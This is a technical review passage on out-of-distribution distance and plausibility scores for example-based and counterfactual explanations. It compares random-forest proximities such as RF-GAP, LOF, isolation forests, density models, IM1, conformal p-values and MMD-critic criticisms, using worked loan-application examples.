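The two share a leaf in four of the five trees, so the original proximity is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. Both are out-of-bag only in tree 5, where they share a leaf, so the out-of-bag distance is 0. RF-GAP averages the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0 from the last three trees, which gives a proximity of 0.25 and a distance of 0.75. The distance between the same pair in the same forest therefore ranges from 0 to 0.75, depending on which proximity is used.

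RF-GAP follows the way a forest makes predictions, because the in-bag cases in a leaf determine that leaf's prediction. Rhodes and colleagues proved that a vote weighted by RF-GAP proximities exactly reproduces the forest's out-of-bag predictions, apart from ties. They also tested this on 19 datasets. On one of them, Sonar, the forest's out-of-bag error was 16.9%. The weighted vote had the same error with RF-GAP, but its error differed by 6.6 percentage points with the out-of-bag proximity and by 14.5 with the original proximity. Across the datasets, the original proximity usually made the training error look much too low. These results are good evidence that RF-GAP reflects what the forest has learned, but they don't show that the distance to the nearest case measures isolation well.

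### Why dense regions can look far away

In each tree where case i is out-of-bag, the in-bag cases in i's leaf share a total weight of 1 in proportion to their number of copies in the bootstrap sample. RF-GAP averages these weights over all such trees, so a case's proximities to all the others always sum to 1. The original proximity has no such limit, and a case can have a proximity of 1 to any number of neighbours.

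The nearest distance therefore depends on leaf size. Suppose a case always shares its leaf with the same 20 in-bag cases, one copy of each. Each then has a proximity of 1/20, so the nearest distance is 0.95. If it always shares its leaf with the same 2 in-bag cases, each has a proximity of 1/2 and the nearest distance is 0.5. Breiman's proximity gives a distance of about 0 in both situations, because these neighbours share the case's leaf in every tree.

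In a real forest no case is in-bag for every tree, but if the 20 neighbours are in-bag equally often, each still gets about 1/20. The neighbours may also change more from tree to tree. In the last row of this table, a case shares its leaf with 2 others at a time, drawn evenly from a pool of 20.

| Neighbours in the leaf | Distance by the original proximity | Distance by RF-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 in every tree | 0 | 0.95 |
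| The same 2 in every tree | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 at a time from a pool of 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If the nearest RF-GAP distance is d, at least 1/(1 − d) cases must share the total proximity of 1. A distance of 0.95 therefore implies at least 20 neighbours, but it doesn't show whether the same neighbours share the case's leaf in every tree or different ones do in different trees. An ordinary applicant with 20 close counterparts can score 0.95, while the surgeon scores 0.5 if the bank has lent to two other people like him. The ordinary applicant then appears farther from the training data than the surgeon, which is the opposite of what an out-of-distribution distance should show.

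Dividing by leaf size makes sense for measuring how similar two cases are. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the intuition that sharing a very large leaf is weaker evidence of similarity than sharing a small one. The paper applies this to KeRF, another proximity that divides by leaf size and so has much the same problem here. Breiman's version doesn't reverse the order of the two applicants, but it also can't distinguish 20 constant neighbours from 2.

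The size of this effect depends on how the trees were grown. A tree that stops splitting at pure leaves can leave a large group undivided deep inside a class, where many typical cases lie. Limiting tree depth also makes leaves larger. Yampolsky and colleagues tuned the maximum depth separately for each dataset, so differences in tree depth may partly explain why RF-GAP distances differ between datasets.

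### Self-proximity, asymmetry and rescaling

Rhodes and colleagues set the RF-GAP proximity of a case to itself to zero so that the proximities sum to 1. They note that the exact value doesn't affect predictions, which leave the case out. It affects out-of-distribution distance, though, because the zero keeps the example's distance to itself from being the minimum.

Other uses need a more conventional similarity. *Supervised Manifold Learning via Random Forest Geometry-Preserving Proximities* (Rhodes, 2023) rescaled the proximities so that the largest is 1, made them symmetric and set every self-proximity to 1. *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning* (Aumon, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead set each self-proximity to the average share that a case has of its own leaf in the trees where it is in-bag, because a value of 1 would weigh as much as all the other proximities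 combined. This share is never smaller than the case's proximity to any other case. Both versions require removing the self-proximities before looking for the nearest neighbour.

Dividing all the proximities by the same number changes the distances but not their order. If the largest proximity in the data is 0.5, dividing by it turns distances of 0.5 and 0.95 into 0 and 0.9. Rescaling each case separately would give every nearest neighbour a proximity of 1, so every example would score 0. For their plots, Rhodes and colleagues used the square root of 1 − proximity, which keeps the order and turns 0.5 and 0.95 into 0.71 and 0.97.

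When proximity is asymmetric, averaging the two directions can change how cases rank by distance, including which is nearest. The proximity of i to j comes from the trees in which i is out-of-bag, and the proximity of j to i comes from the trees in which j is out-of-bag. If these proximities are 0.5 and 0.1, the distance (one minus proximity) is 0.5 from i to j and 0.9 from j to i. Averaging the proximities, as Aumon and Ni's group did, gives a distance of 0.7.

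Averaging the two directions also makes it hard to compare retrieved and generated examples fairly. A generated example was not used to train any tree, so it counts as out-of-bag in all of them. It therefore has proximities to the training cases, but the training cases have none to it. A fair comparison would use only the proximities from the example to the training cases, for both kinds of example.

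### Beyond the edge of the data

All three proximities can also be the same for moderate and extreme values. If the last question in a tree is whether the loan exceeds $40,000, applicants who want $60,000 and $60 million go to the same leaf. Feng, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, warn that points in such an unbounded region may have exactly the same proximities to the training cases. A generated example can then become more absurd without its distance increasing.

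Feng and colleagues wanted a forest to recognise cases from classes missing from its training data, a task called open-set recognition. They averaged the two directions of RF-GAP, then used the average to learn a Mahalanobis distance that weights each original feature by how much it affects the forest's similarities. Because this is again a distance between feature values, $60 million is far from $60,000 as long as the loan amount has any weight.

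The neighbour method compares a case's average distance to its nearest neighbours with its average distance to the nearest cases of other classes, and labels the case unknown if the ratio is too high. The test used simulated data with seven groups, only three of which were in the training data. An ordinary forest classified only 35% of the test cases correctly, because it had to assign every unknown case to a known class. The neighbour method reached 84% with Euclidean distance and 94% with the learned distance. Accuracy on the known classes fell slightly, from 96.6% to 95.9%. The learned distance also improved the recognition of unknown classes on iris flowers and handwritten digits, which suggests that the forest's feature weights are useful even when its raw proximities are not.

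### Proximities for other models

Gradient-boosted trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier trees, and they don't contribute equally to the model. Aumon and Wolf's group describe a proximity that weights each leaf two cases share by the tree's contribution. Another method, AXIL, gives each training case a weight for its influence on a prediction. Some weights are negative, so 1 minus the weight can exceed 1 and is hard to interpret as a distance.

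*Forest Proximities for Time Series* (2024) extended RF-GAP to proximity forests, whose trees compare whole series rather than single features. Shaw and colleagues then extended it to any data with a pairwise distance, including graphs, though the user still has to choose the distance. At each branching, the method picks one random example per class and assigns every other case to the closest example. It tries several such splits and keeps the one that separates the classes best. On a set of 1,113 protein graphs, their forest classified 78% of the test cases correctly, compared with 63% for a nearest-neighbour method using the same distance.

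They also propose a distance for any trained classifier that is 0 if the classifier gives two cases the same class and 1 otherwise. They designed it for filling in missing values. It would be a poor choice for out-of-distribution distance because it can't distinguish a typical approved application from a bizarre one that the model also approves. The difference between the model's class probabilities would be more informative, but it would still ignore anything that doesn't affect the prediction.

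Computing time is now less of an obstacle. The number of steps needed to compare every pair of cases in every tree grows with the square of the dataset's size. Aumon and Wolf's group compared only cases that share a leaf, and calculated the proximities for a million cases in under a minute.

### Scoring with two distance functions

If a researcher uses the same distance function to choose examples and to evaluate them, the result may favour that function. Yampolsky and colleagues therefore calculate each distance-based measure twice, once with L2 distance and once with RF-GAP. They count one set of examples as better only if it does better with both, and otherwise treat the result as inconclusive. The rule compares rankings rather than values, which is sensible because RF-GAP distances lie between 0 and 1 while L2 distances have no upper limit.

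Agreement between L2 distance and RF-GAP is some evidence for a result because the two functions have different weaknesses. L2 distance depends on scaling and counts irrelevant columns, which affect a forest much less. RF-GAP depends on leaf size, which doesn't affect L2 distance. If the surgeon is further from the training data than John under both functions, the difference is unlikely to be explained by the choice of units alone or by the size of John's leaf alone.

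The rule can be too strict. The application for $60 million has an enormous L2 distance and possibly an unremarkable RF-GAP distance. The result would then be inconclusive, even though anyone who looks at the application can see which distance is right. When the distances disagree, it seems better to look at the example and find out which known weakness explains the disagreement.

The two functions can also agree on a wrong result, because both use the same records. For example, the application that a clerk entered twice has an L2 distance of zero even if its credit score is impossible. When one copy is out-of-bag, the other is in-bag in about 63% of the trees. If no other case shares their leaf in those trees, the RF-GAP distance is at most about 0.37, which is lower than that of the ordinary applicant with 20 close counterparts. Both functions then rate the faulty application as more typical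 than the ordinary one.

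## What other estimates of distance from the training data are used, and do they agree?

Out-of-distribution distance depends on an example's nearest neighbour in the training data, or on a few neighbours in some variants. Many researchers use other scores to check whether an example is plausible. Some scores measure how far the example is from the centre of a class or how densely the data surround it, and others use a model trained to recognise ordinary cases. These scores often disagree about the same example, usually because of differences in how they work.

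### Mahalanobis distance to a class

Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features, can also run from an example e to the average μ of a class:

distance of e from the class = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the class, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The resulting distance is measured in standard deviations instead of the features' own units, such as dollars or points.

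Like the mean distance to a class, Mahalanobis distance can fail when the class is split into separate groups. An example in the empty space midway between two equal groups has a distance of 0. Extreme cases also distort the covariance. Among the four approved applications at the bank with eight on file, A4 has a distance of 1.48 and A2 has 1.50, although A4's nearest neighbour is four steps away and A2's is only one. A4's large loan increases the covariance so much that A4 no longer looks unusual. Four cases are very few, but a bank with a few hundred applications would have a similar problem if it used thirty features, because it would need to estimate 465 variances and covariances for each class.

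### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares how crowded the space around an example is with how crowded it is around the example's neighbours. The user chooses a distance function, a reference set and a number of neighbours, k. The calculation has four steps:

k-distance of x = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

reach(e, x) = the larger of dist(e, x) and the k-distance of x

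density of e = 1 / (average of reach(e, x) over the k nearest neighbours of e)

LOF of e = (average density of those neighbours) / (density of e)

An LOF near 1 means the example's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. *ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, interprets values above 1 as a sign of a relatively sparse region. With k = 2, A4 has an LOF of 3.5 and A2 has 0.9, so LOF flags A4 as isolated, while Mahalanobis distance does not.

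LOF can also contradict the nearest-neighbour distance. Suppose a bank has small loans on file at every $100 from $5,000 to $6,000, and large ones at every $20,000 from $200,000 to $400,000. An algorithm generates two requests, one for $6,500 and one for $310,000.

| Invented request | Distance to the nearest loan | LOF with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | $500 | 3.7 |
| $310,000 | $10,000 | 1.0 |

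The larger request is twenty times as far from the data as the request for $6,500. The local outlier factor (LOF) still scores the larger request as ordinary and the smaller one as an outlier, because $500 is a wide gap among loans that are $100 apart. If the bank caps small loans at $6,000, the LOF result is right, since nobody could get $6,500. If there is no cap and the bank just has few records, the request for $6,500 is harmless and its LOF score is too high.

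An example can be identical to a real case and still be an outlier under the local outlier factor (LOF). *DCFO* (2025) looks for the changes that would make LOF classify an outlier as an inlier. Its simplest baseline moves the outlier onto the nearest inlier, but this doesn't always work because LOF depends on relative densities.

LOF also ignores classes (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2021, *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*), so, like the nearest-neighbour distance, it needs a reference set restricted to the target class.

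The reference set matters in another way in *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), which generates counterfactuals that respect causal rules, such as that a person's age cannot decrease. *FCx* defines LOF among the counterfactuals themselves, so a generator that produces a thousand similar but absurd examples could score about 1 on all of them, because each lies among many others like it. *ElliCE* avoids this by measuring against the training data. *CONFEX* reports LOF only as +1 for plausible or −1 for implausible, so an example just past the cut-off counts the same as one far beyond it.

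### Isolation forests

An isolation forest relies on unusual cases being easy to separate from the rest. Each tree picks a random feature, cuts it at a random value and repeats this on both sides until every case stands alone. The surgeon with the $400,000 loan may be alone after three or four cuts, while John, who resembles many other applicants, needs far more. The usual score is:

score of e = 2^(−h/c)

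Here h is the average number of cuts that e needs, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. For 256 cases c is about 10.2, so an example that needs 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 cuts scores 0.76. More unusual cases score higher, although some software reverses the scale.

Like random-forest proximities, the score doesn't reflect how far outside the range of the training data an example lies, because the cuts fall only within that range. A request for $60 million gets the same score as an otherwise identical one for $400,000, the largest loan on file. The forest can also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, because each cut uses only one feature.

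To get a yes-or-no answer from an isolation forest, the user sets its contamination, the share of the training data to call outliers. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) explains that raising contamination makes the forest classify more cases as outliers. The percentage of counterfactuals flagged therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice. Isolation forest scores also can't show further improvement once they reach their maximum. In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), a new method reached the maximum of 1.000 on six of eight datasets.

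### Density models

A density model learns to approximate the distribution that produced the training data, and assigns a probability density to any example. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) makes density part of its definition of a counterfactual, which must be close to the query, have the target class and have a density above some threshold. An adversarial example, which has tiny changes that fool the classifier, meets the first two conditions and differs only in its estimated density, which is below the threshold.

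They measure density by the number of bits needed to encode the example, compared with the query:

extra bits per feature = (log₂ p(query) − log₂ p(example)) / number of features

Small differences in the reported score can correspond to very large differences in density. For an image of 784 pixels, 0.1 extra bits per pixel adds up to about 78 bits, so the model assigns the example a density about 4 × 10²³ times lower. Many models can't calculate the density exactly, so Vaeth and colleagues also allow standard substitutes, such as a lower bound on the density.

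The score is negative when the example needs fewer bits than the real query, but this may not be a good result. With a hundred independent, normally distributed features, an applicant who is average on every feature needs about 72 bits fewer than a typical real applicant, or −0.72 per feature, even though almost no real applicant resembles them. This calculation already assumes a perfect density model, so better training wouldn't help.

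Learned density models add further errors. For example, they often assign high densities to unfamiliar inputs. A more defensible test would check whether an example's density is typical of real cases, and reject densities that are too high as well as those that are too low.

### Reconstruction error and IM1

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a case into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the case from them. If it was trained on approved applications, it should rebuild another ordinary approval well and an unusual one badly. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original case and the rebuilt version.

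Van Looveren and Klaise used this for counterfactuals in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019). Their IM1 score uses two autoencoders, one trained on the counterfactual's class and one on the query's:

IM1 = (squared error of the target-class autoencoder) / (squared error of the original-class autoencoder)

A lower IM1 is better. In one example, the query is a handwritten 5 and the counterfactual should look like a 3. An unconvincing 3 scores 1.81, because the autoencoder for fives rebuilds it better than the one for threes. A more convincing 3 scores 1.04, so the autoencoder for fives still does slightly better.

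IM1 is a ratio, so it discards the size of the errors. If both autoencoders reconstruct an image of noise with an error of 50, its IM1 is 1.0. A clear image of a 3 with errors of 1.04 and 1 gets a worse score, 1.04. IM1 indicates which of two classes an example resembles more, but gives little indication of whether it resembles either. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) calls the score potentially "deceiving" and cites a recommendation to report both errors as well as their ratio. *Unifying VXAI* adds that reconstruction quality may vary between classes, so a class that is easy to reconstruct can shift the ratio.

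A companion score, IM2, takes the squared difference between the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction and that of an autoencoder trained on all classes, and divides it by the sum of the example's absolute feature values. Published definitions of IM2 don't always match. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) says in words that IM2 uses the counterfactual's class, but its formula uses the query's class. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* found that, on more complex datasets, neither IM1 nor IM2 clearly separated three methods of generating counterfactuals. IM1 is still used, for instance by Duell and Fan in 2026.

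### Conformal p-values

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Conformal methods supply one by comparing the example with real cases that the detector has not trained on, called calibration cases. If there are n of them and higher scores mean stranger cases:

p-value of e = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high as e) / (n + 1)

Suppose a bank sets aside 99 applications, and three of them score at least as high as an invented one. The invented application's p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If the bank rejects every application with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will wrongly reject at most 5% of new real applications on average. This holds for any score and any distribution, as long as the new applications come from the same process as the ones set aside.

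The guarantee only limits false alarms. A useless score, such as a random number, would satisfy it while rejecting 5% of both real and absurd applications. The test also needs enough calibration cases. With eight, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11, so no example could fail at the 0.05 level.

### Scores as penalties and limits

Researchers also build these scores into the search for counterfactuals to avoid implausible examples. DACE, a method from 2020, adds LOF to the objective function it minimises, as Delaney and colleagues describe. A candidate with a poor LOF can still be chosen if it is close enough to the query.

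Some methods set a hard limit on the estimated distance, so it can't be traded off against other goals. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) trains an isolation forest on the target class and requires that isolating the counterfactual take at least a minimum number of cuts on average. The minimum is set so that 10% of the training data would fail it. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025), which is designed to find counterfactuals with few queries to the classifier, has the same effect because it gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that fails a local outlier factor (LOF) test.

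A score stops being independent evidence once an algorithm has optimised it. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of impossible applications. It works well for occasional checks, but a search that tries 1,000 impossible applications will find about ten that pass, and it may return one of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target.

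Guerrero and Rojas measure plausibility with affinity, a smoothed version of LOF in which 1 is best. On German credit records, ACE averages 0.94 and BayCon averages 0.23. ACE discards candidates that fail a LOF test, so its high score mainly confirms that the filter works. Affinity also makes up an eighth of the overall score used to rank the methods. Markou and colleagues likewise use LOF "both as a learnable parameter and as a metric", so a low LOF is weak evidence that their counterfactuals are plausible, though they may well be.

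In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) deals with this by using different detectors for the search and the evaluation. The classifier is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. The strictest version of the search accepts a counterfactual only if it passes conformal tests at the 5% level with an isolation forest, LOF and a nearest-neighbour score. Ali then checks the results with a Gaussian mixture, which models the density as a sum of bell curves, and a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the training data.

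On Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrowers' records, the Gaussian mixture flagged 56% of the counterfactuals from the unrestricted search and 13% of those from the strictest one. Most of that difference arose because the two searches succeeded on different sets of queries. The unrestricted search found a counterfactual for 92% of the queries, but the strictest search found one for only 32%, and these were probably the easier queries. Ali also compared the searches on 540 queries for which both succeeded. The share flagged was lower for the strictest search, by 17 percentage points according to the Gaussian mixture and by 3.5 according to the one-class SVM.

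This is fairly good evidence that the limits improve plausibility, because neither of the two detectors was used in the search. However, they were trained on the same kind of records, so an error in the data could skew all five. The limits also made the suggested changes larger, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations of the features across the 540 queries, and left most applicants with no counterfactual.

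### Do the estimates agree?

Ali's results before any filtering allow a direct comparison of the five detectors, because all five scored the same counterfactuals with thresholds set at the 5% level. The table also includes real cases from the favourable class in Adult, a set of census records.

| Detector | Flagged, real Adult cases | Flagged, Adult counterfactuals | Flagged, Give Me Some Credit counterfactuals |
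|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 7% | 9% | 83% |
| LOF | 4% | 9% | 47% |
| Nearest neighbours | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Gaussian mixture | 8% | 7% | 56% |
| One-class SVM | 7% | 16% | 16% |

The detectors nearly agree on the real cases, as they should, because conformal calibration equalises how often they reject real cases. But calibration doesn't determine which unusual cases each detector rejects, and the detectors disagree on the counterfactuals. The one-class SVM, for example, is the strictest detector on Adult and by far the most lenient on Give Me Some Credit, so a detector's strictness can depend on the dataset.

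The filter results also suggest that a counterfactual can satisfy one score without moving any closer to satisfying another. When the search on Give Me Some Credit had to satisfy LOF alone, the share of counterfactuals that LOF flagged fell from 47% to 4%, but the isolation forest still flagged 83%. Even after the strictest search, which included an isolation forest test, the isolation forest flagged 30%, which is harder to interpret. Ali attributes this to the reference threshold used in the evaluation, which makes the isolation forest figures less certain than the others.

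Delaney, Greene and Keane had earlier found similar disagreement for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart readings. Their paper, *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020), compared two methods of generating counterfactuals on five datasets. One, following Wachter and colleagues, searches for a small change that alters the class. The other, Native Guide, adapts the nearest unlike neighbour. The researchers then checked the counterfactuals with four detectors: an isolation forest, LOF, and a one-class SVM applied both to the raw series and to a transformed version.

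On the Chinatown traffic dataset, the four detectors flagged 48%, 11%, 44% and 87% of the counterfactuals from the Wachter-style method. These figures vary too widely to show how many of the counterfactuals are implausible. But the detectors mostly ranked the two methods the same way. Across five datasets and four detectors, Native Guide had a smaller share of its counterfactuals flagged in 18 of 20 comparisons. Of the other two, both using LOF, one was a tie and one favored the Wachter-style method. The training sets were small, with only 20 series for Chinatown, which may explain some of the variation.

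The ranking is less stable when the methods are closer in quality or fail in different ways. *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (2022) compared a new method, SETS, with Native Guide and CoMTE. SETS ranked first under every detector, but the detectors disagreed about second place. The one-class SVM flagged about ten times as many of CoMTE's counterfactuals as Native Guide's, whereas the isolation forest and LOF found fewer outliers among CoMTE's.

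A larger comparison shows much the same pattern. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce counterfactuals in one step and compared it with four other methods on 13 datasets. They scored the results with an isolation forest, LOF and a one-class SVM, each trained only on the original training data. The new method averaged about 0.15 with the isolation forest and close to 0 with the other two, where lower is better. Three of the four other methods were about as good under LOF, but under the isolation forest the other methods' scores ranged from 0 to 1. The new method's advantage therefore looks small if judged by LOF alone and large if judged by the isolation forest alone. The new method didn't optimise any of the three scores, so they are better evidence than ACE's affinity.

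Distance estimates agree most easily on cases that are very unlike the training data. Delaney and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of both digits and clothes. The images that LOF flagged also had lower trust scores, which compare the distances to different classes. Their scores averaged 0.97, against 1.32 for the other images. But it is much easier to tell a shirt from an eight than a slightly odd loan application from an ordinary one, and plausibility checks mostly have to make subtle distinctions like the one between loan applications.

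It therefore seems reasonable to trust a ranking that several different detectors share, but to distrust the percentage from any one detector. When detectors disagree about a single example, the disagreement is worth investigating. If the nearest-neighbour distance is small but LOF is high, as with the $6,500 loan, the example probably lies just outside a dense group, and someone who knows the bank's rules can say whether the gap is real.

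### When the training data are unavailable

Computing a nearest-neighbour distance or LOF requires the stored cases, which a bank may be unwilling to share with an outside auditor. Other scores need only a summary, such as the averages and covariances of each class, which the bank could provide for Mahalanobis distance. For a conformal test, it could also provide the calibration scores without the applications used to compute them.

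Guerrero and Rojas allow something similar in ACE. The user can generate the starting cases instead of drawing them from the training data, sampling numerical features from a bell curve with a known mean, variance and limits, and categorical features uniformly. Most of their experiments start with only 30 cases. LOF then measures how well a counterfactual fits this artificial sample. If the user samples each feature separately, the sample will contain 24-year-olds with fifteen years in the same job, and LOF will be unlikely to reject a counterfactual with the same combination.

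A trained density model preserves more of the data's structure. Vaeth and colleagues use one because the true distribution is unknown. Once trained, the model can also score new examples without the original cases. This helps when the dataset is too large to search, because the time to score an example does not grow with the number of training cases. However, the user then depends entirely on the model and has no nearest real case to inspect when a score seems wrong.

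## Why are criticisms and boundary cases expected to lie further out?

Researchers generally expect prototypes to lie close to the rest of the training data and other kinds of example to lie further out. Yampolsky and colleagues expect criticisms to lie further out because they are unusual cases, and counterfactuals and semi-factuals to do so because they approximate the decision boundary. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes prototypes as the cases nearest the data distribution and criticisms as the farthest from it.

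The expectation holds only if prototypes lie in dense regions of the data, and both the cases they represent poorly and the decision boundary lie in sparse ones. The assumption about prototypes is the safest, but it can fail. Suppose a bank's approved applications form two tight groups of 50, ten units apart, with one lone application halfway between them. The lone application's total distance to the others is 500, while a group member's is 505. The lone application has the smallest total, so it is the medoid of the class despite being the most isolated member. Choosing two medoids solves the problem here, because each group then gets its own.

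Yampolsky and colleagues also tried a method that picks the case with the highest total proximity to its nearest neighbours of the same class. The method can favour small groups when used with RF-GAP, because each neighbour in a large leaf gets only a small share of the total proximity.

### How MMD-critic chooses criticisms

Kim and colleagues' method is called MMD-critic, after maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of cases differ. It needs a similarity between cases that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They used:

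similarity of x and y = exp(−γ × squared distance between x and y)

The constant γ determines how quickly similarity falls. The discrepancy between the data and the prototypes is then:

MMD² = (mean similarity within the data) − 2 × (mean similarity between data and prototypes) + (mean similarity within the prototypes)

The method starts with no prototypes and keeps adding the case that reduces this number most. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the last term discourages prototypes that resemble each other. To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function, which compares the data and the prototypes at a single point:

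witness(x) = (mean similarity of x to the data) − (mean similarity of x to the prototypes)

The value is positive where the prototypes underrepresent the area around x and negative where they overrepresent it. Kim and colleagues choose criticisms with large absolute values, and add a term that favors criticisms that differ from each other.

The idea of a criticism comes from statistics. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015) used the witness function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its data. Kim and colleagues treated the prototypes as the model, so a criticism marks a place where the chosen prototypes misrepresent the data.

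### Why a criticism need not be an outlier

The witness function is the difference between two rough density estimates, one for the data and one for the prototypes, so it is small where both densities are low. This is a problem for the view that criticisms are outliers, because an isolated case has hardly any data around it for the prototypes to misrepresent.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applications on file: 40 for cars, 39 for homes, 20 for farms and the surgeon's for $400,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, let similarity be 1 within a group and 0 between groups. MMD-critic first picks a car loan and a home loan as prototypes. If a third is allowed, it picks a farm loan.

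| Application | Witness value with two prototypes | Witness value with three prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.33 = 0.07 |
| Home loan | 0.39 − 0.50 = −0.11 | 0.39 − 0.33 = 0.06 |
| Farm loan | 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13 |
| Surgeon | 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 | 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 |

With two prototypes, the first criticism is a farm loan, which has 19 close neighbours, and the surgeon comes last. With three prototypes, a farm loan still has the largest absolute value, but now because one of the three prototypes represents only a fifth of the data. The criticism is then nearly a copy of a prototype.

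The surgeon's 0.01 comes entirely from his similarity to himself, which contributes less as the dataset grows. In the earlier example with eight applications, the isolated application A4 does have the highest witness value. If the prototypes are R2 and A3 and γ is 0.5, A4 scores 0.125, or one eighth, which again comes only from its similarity to itself.

Outliers can still become criticisms through the diversity term, which is the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix. If two farm loans have a similarity of 0.9, choosing both adds log(1 − 0.81), or about −1.7, to the score, which outweighs every witness value in the table. The surgeon resembles nobody else, so adding him doesn't lower the score this way, and the method picks him once it has taken one criticism from each group. A long list of criticisms will therefore probably contain more isolated cases than a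 short one.

This may partly explain why published examples look mixed. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms from a set of handwritten digits "clearly capture outliers". *SPOT* (2021), which selects prototypes by a different method, used a similar witness function on MNIST and also judged the criticisms to be outliers of their digit class. But for pictures of two dog breeds, Kim and colleagues' criticisms included dogs in costumes, which they called "unusual, but potentially frequent". If many owners dress up their dogs, such a picture has close neighbours and a small out-of-distribution distance. These judgements all come from looking at the pictures, and Kim's slides on the method list a comparison with outlier detection as future work.

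Kim and colleagues' pilot study suggests that criticisms, whether or not they are outliers, help people. Four participants assigned new animal pictures to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen pictures. Four people are too few to establish that prototypes and criticisms together work better than prototypes alone.

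The witness function also becomes less informative as features are added. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) warns that the estimate works poorly in high dimensions and repeats Lloyd and Ghahramani's advice to reduce the number of dimensions first. With a very local similarity measure and hundreds of features, almost every case resembles only itself. Every case except the prototypes then has a witness value of about 1/n, where n is the number of cases, and the choice of criticisms depends on tiny differences between these values.

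### Criticisms chosen with a random forest

Yampolsky and colleagues adapted the witness function to random forests. They measured similarity by random-forest proximity and looked for the function's highest value rather than its highest absolute value. Their definition has no diversity term.

With RF-GAP, the formula loses half its content. A case's proximities to all the others sum to 1, so its mean proximity to the data is 1/n, whichever case it is. What remains is:

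witness(x) = 1/n − (mean proximity of x to the prototypes)

The highest possible value is 1/n. A case reaches this value if it never shares a leaf with a prototype in the trees where the case is out-of-bag and the prototype is in-bag. The rule therefore finds cases far from the prototypes, regardless of how dense the data around those cases is.

Suppose the forest for the bank with 100 applications puts car loans, home loans and farm loans in separate leaves, and puts the surgeon with the farm loans whenever he is out-of-bag. If the prototypes are a car loan and a home loan, the other car and home loans have witness values of about −0.003, while the 20 farm loans and the surgeon all have exactly 0.01. The farm loans and the surgeon therefore tie under the rule, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

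It also depends on the order in which the software enters the two cases, since RF-GAP proximity is generally asymmetric, as Aumon and colleagues note. The printed formula puts x first. If the software reverses the order, the first term measures the weight x receives from the other cases, which does vary. That weight could be close to zero for the surgeon, because he may be alone in his leaf in the trees trained on him, and the farm loans would then rank ahead of him.

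The number of prototypes matters too. Yampolsky and colleagues chose the number that gave the best classification on each dataset, which was two for MNIST images of fours and nines. With so few prototypes, an ordinary four may share no leaf with either. As the number rises, more ordinary cases share a leaf with at least one prototype, so the cases that share none are more likely to be unusual.

In one of their own examples, they classified 4,002 investment funds into three categories and plotted them using the forest's original proximities. Some of the funds in one category formed a separate cluster that appeared closer to the other two categories. The criticism came from this cluster and represents it. These funds are outliers relative to their category, but they lie close to one another.

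### Criticisms as cases the model finds hard

Some researchers use "criticism" in another sense. *SAMOSA* (2025), which is about choosing which cases people should label, summarises criticisms as samples that don't fit the model well. This differs from MMD-critic, which doesn't need a model, and brings criticisms closer to boundary cases. In *MARGIN* (2017), another method for finding prototypes and criticisms, criticisms are expected to include boundary cases as well as outliers and cases from under-sampled regions.

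In *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2022) selected criticisms by how easily the model's prediction changed. They trained networks to recognise crackles and wheezes in recordings of breathing, then altered each recording in small steps designed to mislead the network. Recordings that the network still classified correctly after many steps became prototypes, and those it misclassified after one or very few steps became criticisms.

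The method assumes that prototypes are hard to attack because they lie at the centre of their class, and that criticisms are easy to attack because they are outliers. But an example's resistance to attack measures its distance from the boundary and is only weak evidence of how close it is to the centre. By this rule, an applicant with a perfect credit score who wants to borrow five dollars would be a prototype despite his unusual request, because no small change to his application would make the bank refuse him.

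The criticisms may be ordinary recordings. The best of Chang and colleagues' networks had an average recall of 47% across four classes, where guessing would give 25%. A network that makes so many errors probably has boundaries that run through the middle of common sounds, and a recording near such a boundary can have many neighbours.

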